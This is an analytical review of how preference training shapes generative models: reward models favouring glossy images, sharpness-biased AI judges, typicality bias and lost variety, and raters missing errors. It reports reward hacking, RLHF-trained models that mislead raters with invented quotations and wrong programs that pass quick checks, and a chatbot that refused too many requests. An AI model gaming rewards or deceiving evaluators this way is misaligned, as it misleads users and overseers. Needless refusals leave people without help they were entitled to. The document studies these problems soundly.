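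The example is extreme, and HPSv3 training had mixed effects on how well the generator followed prompts. On one test, UniGenBench++, it lowered the generator's score from 61.0 to 58.8 for short prompts and from 64.0 to 62.6 for long ones. On another, TIIF, it raised the score from 65.3 to 68.8 for short prompts and from 62.7 to 64.3 for long ones. The written rules did better than HPSv3 on both tests. So preference training does not always make a generator worse at following prompts, even with a reward model that can overlook a chef the prompt didn't ask for.

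### Do voters want gloss, or does the reward model misread them?

Images may become glossy after preference training for two reasons. Voters may really like gloss, so the generator is matching their preferences. Or the reward model may give high scores to images that voters would reject, because its training data included no votes on similar images. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as the second case, in which scores go up while people find the images worse. Asking people whether they still prefer the tuned images can distinguish the two cases.

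Both explanations can apply to the same generator. Suppose people like colours up to 20% stronger than natural and dislike anything beyond that, and the images they voted on ranged from 20% weaker to 20% stronger. Within this range the more colourful image always wins, so the reward model learns that more colour is better. Training can then push the colours to 60% stronger, a level that none of the voters saw. The voters' taste explains the first 20% of that increase, and the reward model's error explains the rest. A later section gives the general mathematics of such over-optimisation.

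The reward model can also go wrong even if voters don't care about gloss. If newer generators draw better hands and also use stronger colours, they will win votes for the hands, but the reward model may learn to score stronger colours higher too. Ba and colleagues expect reward models that predict people's choices poorly to be especially prone to this mistake. In their tests, HPS predicted 72.9% of choices correctly, and CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text, 60.3%.

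They also point out that some prompts allow higher scores than others. If developers push every image towards the same target score, training still pushes for a higher score when a picture is already as good as its prompt allows, and exaggeration may be the only way to raise it.

The 202 pairs are good evidence that reward models misjudge some images, because few people would choose duplicated limbs if they noticed them. The amount of voting data also matters. When Ban and colleagues trained their reward model on only about 10,000 votes, the tuned generator's win rate, as judged by Gemini, was 53.7%, compared with 64.2% with all the votes. If voters' liking for gloss were the only problem, more votes probably would not help.

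The best evidence about what people think of the finished images comes from Arena's public ranking, where users vote without knowing which generator made which image. Ban and colleagues entered their tuned generators, and FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202. On the usual Elo scale, that 69-point gain means winning about 60% of votes against the original version. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points, which means winning roughly 53%. People did prefer the tuned images, but Ban and colleagues had trained the reward model on votes from the same website, so it had learned the taste of the people who were now judging.

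But those generators had also learned from the checklists. Ban and colleagues did not report human votes on the generators trained on preference alone, which would separate the two explanations. Kao and colleagues did ask people about a generator trained only on HPSv3, as one of four options. Thirty people chose among four images for each of 20 prompts, and 44.8% of their choices went to the generator trained on written rules, where chance would give 25%. This suggests that people preferred its images to those of the HPSv3 generator, but it doesn't show whether they liked the HPSv3 generator's images better or worse than the untuned generator's.

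Arena could settle the question by including several checkpoints from a preference-only run in its ranking. If people's votes rose along with the reward, that would mean people want what the generator learned to make. If their votes rose at first and then fell, the peak would show where the reward model stopped matching their preferences.

### Automated judges that favour sharper photographs

Most of the evidence against preference-only training comes from AI judges, so it depends on whether those judges agree with people. In Ban and colleagues' study, they agreed fairly well on the finished generators. The AI judges put the win rate of the final FLUX.2 version between 57% and 66%, depending on the judge and the reward model, and people's votes implied about 60%. But the judges disagreed with each other about preference-only training. Gemini gave a higher win rate to the generator trained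 on Arena votes than to one trained on PickScore, an older preference model, while GPT-5.4 ranked them the other way around.

In *ATune*, Goyal, Ruiz and Meisami (2026) found a much larger disagreement in photo retouching. Instead of using votes, they added faults such as blur, noise and wrong exposure to 10 million good photographs and trained a model to work out how to undo the damage. Their program, ATune, uses this model to set the sliders in ordinary photo-editing software. Retouching allows a cleaner comparison than image generation, because both versions show the same scene and differ mainly in tone, colour, sharpness and noise.

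In one part of the study, raters compared ATune's edits with NeurOP's on one set of photographs and AdaInt's on another. NeurOP and AdaInt had both learned from experts' edits of photographs in the same collections. Raters gave ATune 46.3% of the votes (95% confidence interval 41.5% to 51.2%), so they may have had no overall preference. But eight of nine automated quality scores were significantly higher for ATune on both sets, and most of the nine were higher for ATune's edit in about 79% of pairs. Goyal and colleagues had used three of the nine scores to build ATune, but five of the other six were also higher for ATune.

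After seeing the votes, Goyal and colleagues looked for a reason and found that ATune's edits were often sharper. They divided the pairs into three equal groups by how much sharper:

| Rival | How much sharper ATune's edit was | Raters' votes for ATune | Pairs where most automated judges favoured ATune |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurOP or AdaInt | least | 39.8% | 60.3% |
| | middle | 50.0% | 86.2% |
| | most | 49.8% | 91.8% |
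| Claude Opus 5 | least | 49.0% | 39.3% |
| | middle | 54.7% | 75.0% |
| | most | 45.4% | 76.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | least | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| | middle | 58.5% | 86.2% |
| | most | 52.5% | 84.2% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are general AI models that set the sliders of the same software. From the least sharpened group to the most sharpened, the judges' support for ATune rose by about 30 to 40 percentage points against every rival. Raters' support rose by 10 points against NeurOP and AdaInt, and fell or hardly changed against the others. The raters' figures each have a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, and edits that differed in sharpness may also have differed in other ways. Still, the judges clearly preferred sharpness much more strongly than the raters did.

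Faithfulness alone does not explain the raters' choices. On the first set, NeurOP's edits were closer than ATune's to an expert's version of the same photograph, while on the second, ATune's were closer than AdaInt's. ATune got slightly less than half the votes on both sets.

The best individual judge, Q-Align, gave the higher score to the edit that most raters chose in 64.0% of pairs, not far below the 67.3% rate at which a single rater agreed with the majority of the others. A large vote partly cancels out errors when people disagree for different reasons, but it does not cancel errors that judges share. A majority vote of all nine judges did worse than Q-Align alone, matching the raters in 61.3% of all pairs and in 55.7% of the comparisons with NeurOP and AdaInt.

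## Familiar wording in text preference data

Some phrasings are much more common than others. If raters favour the common ones, training on their labels could act a little like smoothing by making unusual answers rarer even when they are just as good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters do favour typical text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They attribute it partly to processing fluency, people's liking for what is easy to take in, which a later section discusses.

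They measure typicality with a base model, a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text but has had no further training on instructions or preferences. It assigns a probability to any answer, high for stock phrases and low for odd ones. Their formula for the reward that raters' choices imply is

r = r_true + α × log p + ε

where r_true is how good the answer is at its task, p is its probability under the base model, and ε is the same for every answer to a given prompt. If α is zero, typicality makes no difference to raters. If α is positive, they tend to pick the more typical of two equally good answers.

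### Pairs with equal correctness

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed answers that differed in typicality but not in quality. They used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness, and found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. For each pair, they calculated the difference in average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating.

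The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. By these estimates, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival wins about 59% of the time. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 with Llama and 0.49 with GLM.

These estimates are clearly above zero, but one of two equally correct answers may be clearer or more complete, and raters should find it more helpful. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites research in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the probability range. Garbled text is improbable, so a rater who rejects it for being garbled will seem to favour typicality.

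Length may also matter. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that very short texts can look improbable because the first few tokens are hard to predict and a short text has few later ones to offset them. They reduced the problem by putting the prompt before the story. Zhang and colleagues' formula also accounts for the prompt, but their regression has no term for length. If raters prefer longer answers, and longer answers have higher average log-probabilities, part of α reflects that preference for length.

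Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and counted how often the preferred answer was the more probable one. The ranges cover five base models:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Preferred answer more probable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | people | 51.6% to 56.4% |
| HelpSteer-v2 | people | 56.2% to 60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5% to 60.2% |
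| Skywork Preference | hybrid | 58.8% to 61.7% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the lowest cannot be distinguished from chance. These counts do not control for correctness. The UltraFeedback labels also record GPT-4's choices, and AI judges may have a stronger typicality bias than people. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues in which AI judges gave predictable text higher scores than human raters did. The HelpSteer regression is therefore the best evidence here about human preferences.

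### How a preference becomes an exponent

In the ideal solution from the first section, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues put their reward formula into this solution. The ε term is the same for every answer, so it cancels out. The typicality term becomes exp(α log p / β), which is the same as p^(α/β). Multiplying this by the old probability, p, gives

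new probability ∝ p^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true/β)

Suppose a base model generates one of two jokes about coffee, the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. The jokes have equal true rewards, so only the exponent can change the split between them. If α is zero, the exponent is 1 and training leaves the split at 60 to 40. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the exponent is 5. Raising 0.6 and 0.4 to the fifth power gives 0.0778 and 0.0102, and dividing each by their sum gives a split of 88 to 12.

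Raters with an α of 1 would prefer the first joke in only 60% of comparisons. The tuned model produces it much more often because tuning combines the raters' preference with the base model's existing tendency to produce that joke, and a small β magnifies the effect of the raters' preference.

| α/β | Exponent | Share of the more typical joke | Chance that two requests get the same joke |
|---|---|---|---|
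| 0 | 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 1 | 2 | 69% | 57% |
| 4 | 5 | 88% | 79% |
| 9 | 10 | 98% | 97% |

The second joke never disappears completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with this kind of penalty, every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. But in the bottom row, someone who asked for a joke ten times would have only a 16% chance of hearing the second one at least once.

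The HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula, because the exponent applies to the probability of a whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For an answer of n tokens, that average is the total log-probability divided by n, so the exponent should be 1 + α/(nβ). If β is 0.1 and the jokes are 100 tokens long, the exponent is about 1.06 instead of 6.7, and the 60–40 split becomes 61–39 instead of 94–6.

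The effect on long answers can still be large, because their total probabilities can differ enormously. In the HelpSteer pairs, being one standard deviation more typical multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.42. With β at 0.1, training would multiply that answer's probability relative to the other's by 1.42¹⁰, or about 33. The formula shows which way typicality bias pushes a model, but the size of the effect depends on answer length, the difference in typicality, and β.

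### Poems before and after preference training

Researchers call it mode collapse when a tuned model keeps giving much the same answer even though many others would be acceptable. One of Zhang and colleagues' example prompts is to write a story beginning "Without a goodbye". All three stories they show from ordinary prompting open with a woman called Elara who has vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold.

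To find out when variety disappears, they had the 70-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 write poems, using copies its developers had saved after each stage of training. They scored variety as 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between poems written for the same prompt. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference labels.

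Preference training therefore halved the remaining variety, as typicality bias would predict. But SFT, which doesn't use preference labels, had already removed 24.6 points, more than twice as much as DPO, so typicality bias in the labels can't explain that earlier loss. The experiment also doesn't establish that the bias caused the later loss. To test that, researchers could train one copy of a model on ordinary labels and another on a selection in which the more typical answer wins exactly half the time. If typicality bias is the main cause, the second copy should keep much more of its variety.

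### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, changes only the prompt. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five with their probabilities. The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but gives something like the range of jokes it learned from its original training text when asked for a distribution. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, its figures, averaged over ten trials, were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of training text. Requests for a single state kept producing the same few answers, such as California and Texas.

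They compared three kinds of request across several models. For the human ratings, 30 people per task scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task and measure | One at a time | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic score | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories, automatic score | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
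| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well mattered more for poems and stories, at least to the human raters, who found the stories hardly more varied with a plain list. An AI judge rated poems written with Verbalized Sampling about as good as the others, though Zhang and colleagues warn that less capable models sometimes write worse with this method.

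An independent test was less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left Verbalized Sampling out of its main experiments because it did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, and a limit of 100 answers, the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 89.3% of the valid answers with Llama 8B and 77.6% with GPT-4o. The plain request covered 92.4% and 92.8%. The two prompts also differed in ways other than asking for probabilities. In comparisons between more similar prompts, asking for probabilities raised coverage by 1 to 6 percentage points in three cases and lowered it by about 6 in the fourth.

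The remedy could work regardless of what caused the collapse, so its success isn't evidence for typicality bias. That success does show that a tuned model can still produce many of the answers it rarely gives. Other methods are meant to prevent the collapse during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps good but rare answers when developers select training data, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

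### Loss of variety without biased raters

Several studies from 2026 suggest other causes. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared three versions of the Olmo 3 model with the base model they all came from. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes are percentages of the base model's variety:

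| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same training stages with different data. Think lost most of its variety during SFT, when it learned from answers written by only two AI models. Instruct's SFT data came from more sources, and it kept more variety until DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data largely determines at which stage variety disappears. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, which had already lost most of its variety, so part of Instruct's apparently smaller loss is variety it regained. Instruct's preference data also included pairs judged by a GPT model, so human taste can't explain all the variety it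 lost during DPO.

The answers became more uniform in meaning but not in wording. For Think's stories, the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while the score for variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also found that SFT had the larger effect. They had two families of 7-billion-parameter models write short stories and measured how predictable the stories were to an unrelated base model. After SFT, Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising per token than its base model's, and after DPO they were 24.0% less surprising. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. If preference labels mainly rewarded typical text, DPO should have made the stories even more predictable, but it made them slightly less so. This is a loose test, because typicality in Zhang and colleagues' formula depends on the model's own base version rather than an unrelated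 one.

They then used the same models as judges, asking which of two stories was better. Preference training did not noticeably increase the judges' preference for the more predictable story. The best estimate of the increase was below one percentage point for every trained judge, but with only ten writing prompts, they could not rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

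Some clichés come from the training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A model can learn such a pattern by imitation, whether or not raters prefer it. But the same paper cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it, so the stage responsible seems to differ between models.

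Training for a high reward can also reduce variety without any typicality bias. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward causes this loss of variety, and that the penalty for moving away from the starting model only limits it. Suppose one of the two coffee jokes is slightly better, with a reward 0.2 higher, enough to win 55% of comparisons. If β is 0.05, training multiplies its probability relative to the other joke by e⁴, or about 55. The better joke then makes up 99% of the answers if it started at 60%, and 97% if it started at 40%.

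This suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. Typicality bias favours the answers the base model already gave most often, while strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring answer, even if it is rare. But optimisation doesn't always reduce variety. Think's reinforcement learning had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the variety of the model's outputs rose slightly.

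Even random error in training can make a model repetitive. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, but a model trained on one small sample gives the first answer 70% of the time, and a model trained on another gives it 30% of the time. The models' average equals the human split, but two answers from the same model match 58% of the time, compared with 50% for people.

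Other errors can make a model too varied. Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models. On survey questions, three repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as the human answers did. On programming tasks, the models' repetition ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level. Fine-tuning on enough human answers, without preference labels, brought ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1. Loss of variety after preference training is well established, but typicality bias is only one likely cause, and nobody has measured how much of the loss it causes.

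### How far the comparison with noise removal goes

Typicality bias, like excessive smoothing, can remove rare but valid content. The closest parallel is Blau and Michaeli's experiment, where picking the most probable image turned many noisy digits into blanks that were each plausible on their own. Similarly, a single story about Elara looks fine, and a reader notices the problem only after seeing several. A rater who compares two answers to a prompt sees too few to notice it.

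Whether this loss makes the model less faithful depends on what its answers are for. A researcher who uses a model to simulate a survey needs it to reproduce the whole range of people's opinions. A model that always gives the most common opinion misrepresents that range, even though many people hold that opinion. But a user who wants one good joke is no worse off getting the usual one.

The comparison is weakest for accuracy, because a typical answer can be as accurate as a rare one. The HelpSteer pairs had equal correctness ratings, so raters who chose the more typical answer showed a bias toward typicality but were not choosing the less correct answer.

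Some of the variety that training removes is mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues found that the base model got 56% of single attempts right on a test of elementary maths problems, while Think got 93%. When they counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss of variety remained on a programming test and 83% on a test of following precise instructions, so most of the variety lost on the programming test came from wrong answers.

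If raters can't tell which of two answers is right, the exponent can make a model more or less accurate. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, training with an exponent of 5 raises its accuracy to 88%. If the wrong answer is the typical one and the model starts out right 40% of the time, the same training lowers its accuracy to 12%.

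## Well-written answers that are wrong

Preference training tends to make a model more accurate if raters usually pick the right answer. But checking which answer is right may require looking up a date, running a program or reading a long document, while anyone can see in a few seconds that an answer is fluent, confident and neatly laid out. Raters in a hurry may therefore choose a polished wrong answer over a clumsier right one. That choice would be a preference reversal, where fidelity means agreement with the facts or with a source. A separate bias is that answers can also win votes by flattering users or agreeing with them.

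### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident wording hides mistakes. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and added instructions to vary the style. One told the model to be cautious and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers without seeing these instructions. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, leaving out those in which the model refused the request:

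| Style requested | Errors marked by crowdworkers | Errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors at about 60% of the researchers' rate when the style was cautious, 20% when the model had no style instruction, and 10% when the style was assertive. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented the source text. Researchers found this fault in 19.3% of assertive answers, while crowdworkers found it in 2.6%. For cautious answers, the rates were 14.6% and 8.5%. Complex language had no such effect on how many factual errors crowdworkers marked.

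The assertive answers may not have contained more errors than the cautious ones. The researchers checked 300 answers spread over five styles, so each error rate is based on 60 answers at most, and the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers judged about five times as many answers, and they marked factual errors less than a third as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, with no sign that the true error rate was lower.

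The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but few can have checked every fact. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers.

A different group of crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality. Factual errors lowered these scores, but much less than refusals did. Scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though the researchers could not tell whether people liked assertive answers or thought good answers sounded assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same quality score. The researchers call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways. These models and their error rates are long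 out of date.

### Is a caveat like fine detail?

Smoothing removes detail from a picture, and confident wording may likewise leave out caveats that tell the reader something. Suppose a model is right about a certain kind of question 70% of the time. It can state its answer flatly, or it can say that the answer is about 70% likely. If a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the average squared errors are

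flat statement: 0.7 × (1 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0 − 1)² = 0.30

with the caveat: 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

So the caveat brings the answer closer to the truth on average, and a model that drops it is less faithful.

But the arithmetic is the same as for the black-or-white pixel, with the hedged answer as the grey guess and the flat answer as the sharp pixel that may be wrong. A rater who prefers flat statements therefore resembles the people who chose invented texture in photographs, not the listeners who chose noise reduction. Smoothing a medical scan is a closer comparison, because removing a justified "probably" removes a warning, as smoothing away the grain of a low-dose scan does.

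Some caveats are less useful because, if a model ends every answer with "I may be wrong", readers can't tell which answers to doubt. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the instruction to be cautious added caveats but also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. One model, asked how to make sloe gin, responded that it didn't know and explained how to make ordinary gin. Raters had good reason to mark that answer down. The experiment shows that a cautious manner makes people more alert to errors, but it doesn't show that they would prefer a good answer with its justified caveats deleted. Researchers could test that by showing raters the same answer with and without the caveats.

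### Wrong answers that pass a quick check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when developers train a model on such judgements. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024.

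The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest official tests.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the outputs of each model before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, so they had a reason to look for the right answer instead of the one they liked.

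| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models' outputs were barely more correct, yet raters approved more of them. The last column covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares only wrong outputs. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

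Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so neither group put in less effort. But the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so readers had to rely largely on the model's argument. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The trained model argued more consistently and backed its wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics that readers found convincing.

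After training, the programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so they do not fit the description "well written". Students had trouble following them and relied on tests, but wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. A wrong program from before training passed 58.3% of them, but its clear layout made the mistake easy for raters to find.

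### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of this effect came from faults in the training. They found that the code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories for them and judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the story. The model being trained could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models could not tell whether it had, so they could reward almost nothing except a persuasive argument.

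Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used Arena votes, but gave the full story to both the reward model and the model trained with it, used the newer Llama 3.1, and had the trained model reason before answering. The trained model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With shortened stories and the other changes kept, its accuracy was little better than guessing, so most of the gain came from access to the full story. This is good evidence that training on human votes can make a model more accurate. The reward model was trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and these contained enough information about correctness to raise accuracy by 23 points once the reward model could check arguments against the story.

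Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in a second version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who do not have time to check a long document. That situation is real, and the experiment shows what can happen when nobody checks. But developers would normally let a model read the text it has to answer questions about, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary RLHF.

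The critique by Chandna and colleagues is itself incomplete, because they retrained only one of the three models and did not repeat the human ratings. In programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs, but they did not retrain that model. They also do not dispute how people judged the outputs. Readers who had the full text of the story and three minutes to consult it accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers, whatever led the models to write them. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models became more accurate, while raters accepted far fewer of their wrong outputs.

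### Separating style from quality in chatbot rankings

Public chatbot rankings rely on votes from people who choose what to ask and how carefully to check. In August 2024, the group that ran Chatbot Arena introduced a way of estimating how much of a model's rating comes from length and formatting, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds style to the Bradley–Terry model of the first section:

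log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here β is a model's rating, and each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature: length, headers, bold text or lists. For length, z is a rescaled version of

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the two answers' combined length makes it proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

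The regression estimates the β's and γ's together. Each model takes part in thousands of votes, and its answers vary in length. If a model beats the same opponents more often when its answer is the longer one, the regression attributes the extra wins to length, through γ. A model that nearly always writes long answers then loses the part of its rating that length would explain.

Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is usual after rescaling, an answer that is longer by that much wins 56% of votes between two models with equal ratings. The same advantage in lists gives less than 51%. These effects are small for a single vote, but they moved some models a long way, because many of the ratings were close together:

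| Model | All prompts: before → after | Hard prompts: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

GPT-4o-mini's high ranking on Chatbot Arena puzzled people who expected a small, cheap model to do worse. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its matchups with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini used distinctive lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused too many requests. Style control adjusts for the lists but not for the refusals, which voters had good reason to penalise.

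LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational, so γ doesn't measure style alone. An answer that shows its reasoning is longer and may also be more likely to be right. If voters reward it for being right, the regression will attribute part of the win to length, and models that explain their answers well will be rated lower than they deserve. The method also doesn't measure correctness, so it can show that voters favour long answers but not whether those answers are wrong.

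A later version of the regression, described in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), added tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of contests between the two, before any adjustment for which models wrote them. With all the features in the regression, the coefficients were 0.029 for very positive tone and −0.026 for neutral tone, much smaller than the 0.238 for length. Emoji made almost no difference.

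An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was one of the models that dropped in the ranking after this adjustment. The website's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Developers have an incentive to customize models this way when a public ranking depends on votes, and a vote for a cheerful tone counts as much as a vote for a correct fact.

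In July 2026, Arena launched a ranking based on factual accuracy as well as votes. It checks whether the individual claims in an answer are correct. Arena says that rewarding style is not wrong in itself, because a chatbot has to communicate well, but that stylish answers that hide errors are a deeper worry. It found models largely factual on mathematical tasks and least factual on legal and government ones. Because Arena checks claims directly, it can lower the score of a wrong answer of any length, which style control can't do.

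### Preferring an error or missing it

When a wrong answer wins, the label doesn't show whether the rater missed the error or saw it and preferred the answer anyway. Suppose raters compare a right answer with a more polished wrong one. In one group, raters notice the error 25% of the time. They always reject the wrong answer when they notice the error and pick it 80% of the time when they don't, so it wins 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of comparisons. In another group, everyone notices the error, but 60% still choose the wrong answer. A reward model fitted to either group's labels would score the wrong answer 0.41 higher than the right one.

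More time would change the first group's labels but not the second's. If the first group came to notice the error 75% of the time, the wrong answer's share would fall to 20%, and the reward model would score it 1.39 lower than the right one.

Most of the evidence here concerns errors that people missed. Wen and colleagues asked raters whether each output was correct and paid extra for correct verdicts, so a rater who accepted a wrong output had presumably been fooled. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were also looking for errors when they missed those in assertive answers. The quality scores in that study are harder to interpret because one group gave the scores and another marked the errors. Factual errors may have had a small effect on the scores because the scorers did not mind them or because they did not notice them.

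*Style Over Substance*, by Wu and Aji, compares different flaws more directly. Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and AI models judge answers with deliberate faults, and they report a worrying bias in the ratings of answers with factual errors. A low penalty for these errors would not show whether the raters had noticed them.

When two answers are about equally accurate, it is sensible to choose the better presented one. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants compared a person's notes on ableist language with an AI model's. They agreed with both about equally often when judging sentence by sentence. When asked which they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI model's notes, 23.4% chose the person's, and 32.7% had no preference. The study attributes the difference to style and structure. It measured accuracy by whether participants agreed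 with the notes, so it can't detect errors that fooled them.

People may also suspect an error and let it pass because objecting takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels suggested by an AI system. When they had to correct every label they marked as wrong, they let more errors stand. But they also changed fewer correct labels, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. People with a less favourable attitude to AI were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer errors stand.

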